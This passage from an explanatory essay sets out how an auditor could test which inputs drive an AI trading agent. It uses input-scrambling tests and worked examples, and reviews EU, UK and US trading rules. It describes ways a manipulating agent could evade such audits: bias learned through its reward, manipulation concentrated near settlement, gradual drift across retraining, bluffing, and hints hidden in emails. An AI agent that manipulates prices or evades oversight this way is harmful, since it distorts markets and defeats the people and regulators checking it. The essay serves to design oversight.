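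An agent may also notice something in public data that other traders have missed. Suppose satellite pictures show whether a car maker is running extra shifts and whether its dealers' lots are full. Extra shifts are good news if the lots are empty, because the company is meeting strong demand, and bad news if they are full, because unsold cars are piling up. With fewer shifts, full lots are good news because the company is clearing its stock, and empty lots are bad news because it is losing sales. If all four combinations are equally common, neither fact predicts anything by itself, but the two together do. An auditor who tested each input separately would wrongly conclude that the agent had no useful information.

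She should test the agent's combined forecast instead. Many trading agents produce orders without stating a forecast. For these agents, she can set the external position to zero and use the resulting order as the forecast, as long as she has also removed the agent's own effect on prices.

A stolen earnings report would pass this test. The list of sources and times could help expose the theft, for example if a feed delivered the figures twenty minutes before the company published them. But finding out how a supplier got its data requires a separate investigation, so certifying a signal as informative doesn't establish that the agent may lawfully use it.

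### Scrambling one input at a time

The auditor can test how much each input matters by shuffling its recorded values among the days, leaving the other inputs alone, and rerunning the agent. If the agent's orders don't change, it wasn't using that input in those tests. The statistician Leo Breiman used a version of this technique in 2001 to find which inputs a prediction program relied on, and it is now common in machine learning.

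Suppose the agent's order is

x = as + by,

where s is a signal about value and y is the number of contracts it holds that pay more when the price rises. Both average zero and have a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other. Let a = 1 and b = 0.5. In Kyle's one-round market with λ = 0.5, this is exactly the best order for a trader who knows that the asset is worth s more than its starting price and also holds y contracts.

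The order's variance is a² + b² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the signal accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of it. The agent's impact is λx, so the signal also accounts for 80% of the impact's variance.

Scrambling gives the same answer, and the auditor doesn't need to know the formula. If she replaces s with its value from another day, the average squared change in the order is 2. If she replaces y instead, it is 0.5. The signal's share is 2/(2 + 0.5), which is again 80%. To measure impact directly, she would run both versions of each order through a market simulator. If the agent trades many times a day, she has to rerun the whole day, because changing one morning order can change what the agent holds and sees in the afternoon.

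It would be a mistake to read 80% as the share of orders based on information. The position drives part of every order, except when y happens to be zero:

| Signal | Contracts | Order | Part due to the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Buys 1 | None |
| 1 | 1 | Buys 1.5 | Buys 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | Buys 1 | Buys 1 |
| 0.2 | −1 | Sells 0.3 | Sells 0.5 |

The top row is the informed trader from the matched pair, and the third row is the contract holder. In the bottom row, the agent sells even though its signal is slightly positive. The contracts outweigh the signal in about 30% of orders, and in about 15% they make the agent trade against the signal.

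The agent still makes prices much more accurate on average. With λ fixed at 0.5, the average squared error in the price is 1.25 without the agent and 0.56 with it. If the agent ignored its contracts, the error would be 0.50. Taking them into account raises its average profit from 0.50 to 0.625, because it gains 0.25 on the contracts and makes 0.125 less on the shares.

The variance shares also leave out direction. If b were −0.5, the contracts would still account for 20%, but the agent would be selling when it held contracts that gain from a higher price. Hedgers often do this to reduce their risk, and their selling pushes the price against their own contracts. With a positive b, the agent pushes the price in favor of its contracts. This is more suspicious but doesn't prove manipulation, because the buyer who replaces each expiring contract with a share has a b of 1.

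### What a certificate could claim

An auditor who found these results could truthfully write something like this:

> We tested version 12 of the agent in simulation, using the inputs listed. Its signal predicted value in periods when the agent was not trading. The signal accounted for 80% of the variance in its orders and its external position for 20%. The position affected nearly every order, and its effect on the orders pushed the price in the direction that made the position more valuable.

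She could add that the agent's impact made prices more accurate on average in the simulation, but she couldn't certify every order as informative or say that any particular order was 80% informative.

For a single order, she can rerun the agent with the same signal and no contracts. With the formula above, this separates the two parts exactly, but the method can fail for other agents. Suppose an agent buys one share only if it has a good signal and holds contracts. Removing either the signal or the contracts cancels the order, so each seems responsible for all of it.

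The auditor could issue a much stronger certificate if changing the agent's external position never changed an order. That would be good evidence that the agent doesn't trade to benefit contracts the auditor knows about, but it wouldn't rule out a scheme like Mani's, which needs no outside contracts. An informed agent could also bluff by selling on good news to buy at a lower price later. Scrambling would lead the auditor to attribute all of that agent's impact to a genuine signal, so the auditor would also need to check whether better news ever makes the agent sell.

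Averaging over all orders can also hide manipulation. Suppose an agent's contracts influence its orders only in the last minutes before the exchange sets a benchmark price. If 1% of its orders fall in those minutes, and b is 2 then and zero otherwise, the contracts account for less than 4% of the variance over all orders but 80% in those minutes. The auditor should therefore report results near settlement separately.

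### Inputs that move together

Real signals and positions are rarely independent. An agent's owner who expects the price to rise may buy both shares and contracts, so good signals and large positions tend to occur together. If the correlation between s and y is 0.5, the variance of the order rises from 1.25 to 1.75. The signal contributes 1, the contracts contribute 0.25, and the correlation between them contributes the remaining 0.5. The signal's share is 57% if the auditor assigns it none of that 0.5 and 86% if she assigns it all. An even split gives 71%, but the data provide no reason to prefer an even split.

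Shuffling one input at a time would still give 80%, because it breaks the connection between the two inputs. The auditor can avoid this ambiguity by reporting how much the order changes when she changes only the position. She would still find that the agent buys half a share for each extra contract. But she may be testing the agent in situations it never saw in training, such as a good signal with a negative position, and its behavior there may be a poor guide to how it trades in practice.

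A second input may also reveal the position. If its contracts pay out daily, as DRW's futures did, an agent could learn about them from its cash balance. Suppose it uses both equally:

x = s + 0.25y + 0.25z,

where z is an exact copy of y. If the auditor scrambles y and z separately, each seems to contribute 0.0625 to the variance, or 0.125 together. If she scrambles them together, she finds the true contribution, 0.25. She should scramble everything related to an external position as a group.

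### A position the agent never sees

The benchmark position isn't always one of the agent's inputs. In Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation, it was part of the manipulator's reward. An agent that always holds the same position in training can learn to favor that position without receiving any data about it.

Suppose the designer trains the agent with 2 contracts every time. Its best order is then

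x = s + 1.

All the variation in the agent's orders comes from the signal, so a scrambling test would attribute 100% of the variance to information. But the agent also buys one extra share every time, and raises the price by 50 cents for no reason related to value.

The auditor can catch this by giving the agent a neutral signal and checking whether it still buys. She should also read the reward function, since a more complicated agent might hide the bias better. If the reward includes an external position, the designer can train a second agent with that position left out of the reward, and the auditor can compare the two agents' orders. Agents trained the same way can behave differently by chance, so she would need several of each kind.

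None of this helps if the auditor doesn't know about the position, because it belongs to someone else or the owner keeps it in a separate account. She might see an instruction to trade aggressively before the close, but not the reason for it.

### After retraining

An audit applies only to the version the auditor tested. Suppose the designer updates the agent every week and each update raises b by 0.05. After ten updates, b has risen from zero to 0.5, and the position's share of the variance has risen from zero to 20%. No single update raises that share by more than about 3 percentage points, so someone who compared each version only with the previous one might not notice the increase.

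The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets regulator, warns about a similar problem. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) tells firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It says retesting would be good practice after changes such as retraining a machine learning component or replacing a data feed. The designer of an agent that keeps learning while it trades would have to freeze the agent between audits or repeat the main tests automatically.

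### Agents that read text

An agent built on a language model may read news articles, company filings, emails and web pages, so its list of inputs can grow every minute. If it writes notes to itself, its own earlier output also becomes an input.

Scrambling text is also less precise than scrambling a number. If the auditor swaps Tuesday's article for Thursday's, she changes the company, the date and the tone along with the news. She would learn more by changing only one fact, such as whether profits rose or fell. She also has to repeat each test many times, because a language model's output is often partly random and the same text can produce different trading orders.

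Tests on past data can be misleading too. If the model's training text included articles about a company's collapse, it may appear to predict that collapse when the auditor tests it on earlier news. She should test it on events from after its training data ends.

An external position may appear in the agent's inputs only as a hint. A remark like Boesky's to Mulheren could reach the agent in an email and affect its orders without mentioning any contracts. The auditor can test the remark's effect by deleting it and rerunning the agent, but she has to find it first.

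### What European rules already require

Firms that trade with algorithms already have to keep some of the records an auditor would need. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, appears under the title *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms* and requires these firms to have controls that ensure nobody can use their trading systems for market abuse. A national regulator may ask a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits and tests, and may request further information about its algorithms at any time. An auditor working for a regulator could probably ask about data feeds and rewards, although the article doesn't mention them.

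The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Several of them would support parts of the audit:

| What the auditor needs | What RTS 6 requires | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behind each order | The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible | The inputs the agent used for that order |
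| A safe place to rerun it | A testing environment separate from live trading | Tests with different external positions |
| The market at the time | A surveillance system that can replay orders and trades | A replay without the agent's orders |
| The version that traded | A record of each material software change, who made it and who approved it | Evidence that earlier audit results still apply |
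| Other positions | A check of suspicious trades against the firm's other relevant trading | Positions held outside the firm |

Each year, the firm's risk managers must also review its algorithms and write a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it. The report could include the results of an input audit.

These tests have a different purpose, though. Before deployment, firms have to show that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the exchange's rules, and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. A benchmark manipulator that placed orders smoothly and did what its owner wanted might pass most of these tests. The testing rules also exclude programs that only decide what to buy or sell and leave people to execute the orders manually, although the information or the manipulative motive could enter through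 such a program.

ESMA's briefing brings these duties closer to an input audit. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and scrambling tests would be one way to do that. It also says supervisors should check whether the annual review takes AI into account. A firm that buys its algorithms from a supplier remains responsible for them and should have access to the supplier's data and testing records. The briefing isn't binding, and ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI.

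Firms must also limit the price and size of orders before sending them. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that ESMA expects firms setting these limits to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, including signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI. This gives firms a reason to list their signals, but the limits are meant to stop erroneous orders and disorderly trading, so a firm could comply without checking whether any signal predicts value.

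The EU's AI Act adds little here. ESMA notes that the act doesn't currently treat AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the assessments that high-risk systems must pass before sale don't apply. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

### What firms do in practice

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has checked how well firms follow it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Many had detailed inventories of what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it and where it traded. Some had hired outside auditors to review their self-assessments.

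An auditor could use these inventories as a starting point, but a written objective such as "arbitrage" doesn't show what an algorithm has learned to do. The review also found that some firms tested mainly whether their algorithms worked properly, and considered misconduct more thoroughly when monitoring trades afterwards. That order is a problem for an input audit, whose main advantage is that someone can change the agent's inputs before it trades.

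Algorithms bought from suppliers may be the hardest to audit. Some firms that used them didn't have a good technical understanding of how the suppliers had developed them, and firms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. Such a firm might be able to scramble the inputs it provides, but not those the supplier adds.

In the United States, the market access rule requires a yearly certification that covers a broker's controls but not the inputs that drive a client's algorithm. The rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission explains in its guide *Rule 15c3-5*, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. These brokers need controls that block orders above their credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review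 took place. A chief executive could sign truthfully while a client's agent manipulated prices within its limits.

### No tested audit yet

Kurshan and colleagues reported in 2025 that several US financial regulators were discussing how to supervise AI. Their own proposal comes closest to a continuous audit. A monitor beside each model would inspect its inputs as well as its outputs and record every intervention in a log that nobody can alter, so regulators could later reconstruct what happened. Independent auditors would receive combined data from several firms, with cryptographic signatures to show the evidence is genuine.

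An auditor of inputs would need a fuller log that records everything the agent received before each order, including orders that triggered no intervention. The auditor would also need an individual firm's detailed positions, but the proposal gives outside auditors anonymized, combined data to protect confidentiality. A signature can prove that a signal reached the agent at 6:00 a.m., but not that the signal predicted anything.

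Neither this proposal nor any of the rules and reviews above includes a tested method for dividing a trading agent's impact between information and external positions. The outside auditors in the FCA's review checked firms' self-assessments under RTS 6 and did not attempt this division. Scrambling inputs is a well-established way to see which ones a program uses, but none of these documents measures how often an audit based on it would pass a manipulator or fail an honest trader.
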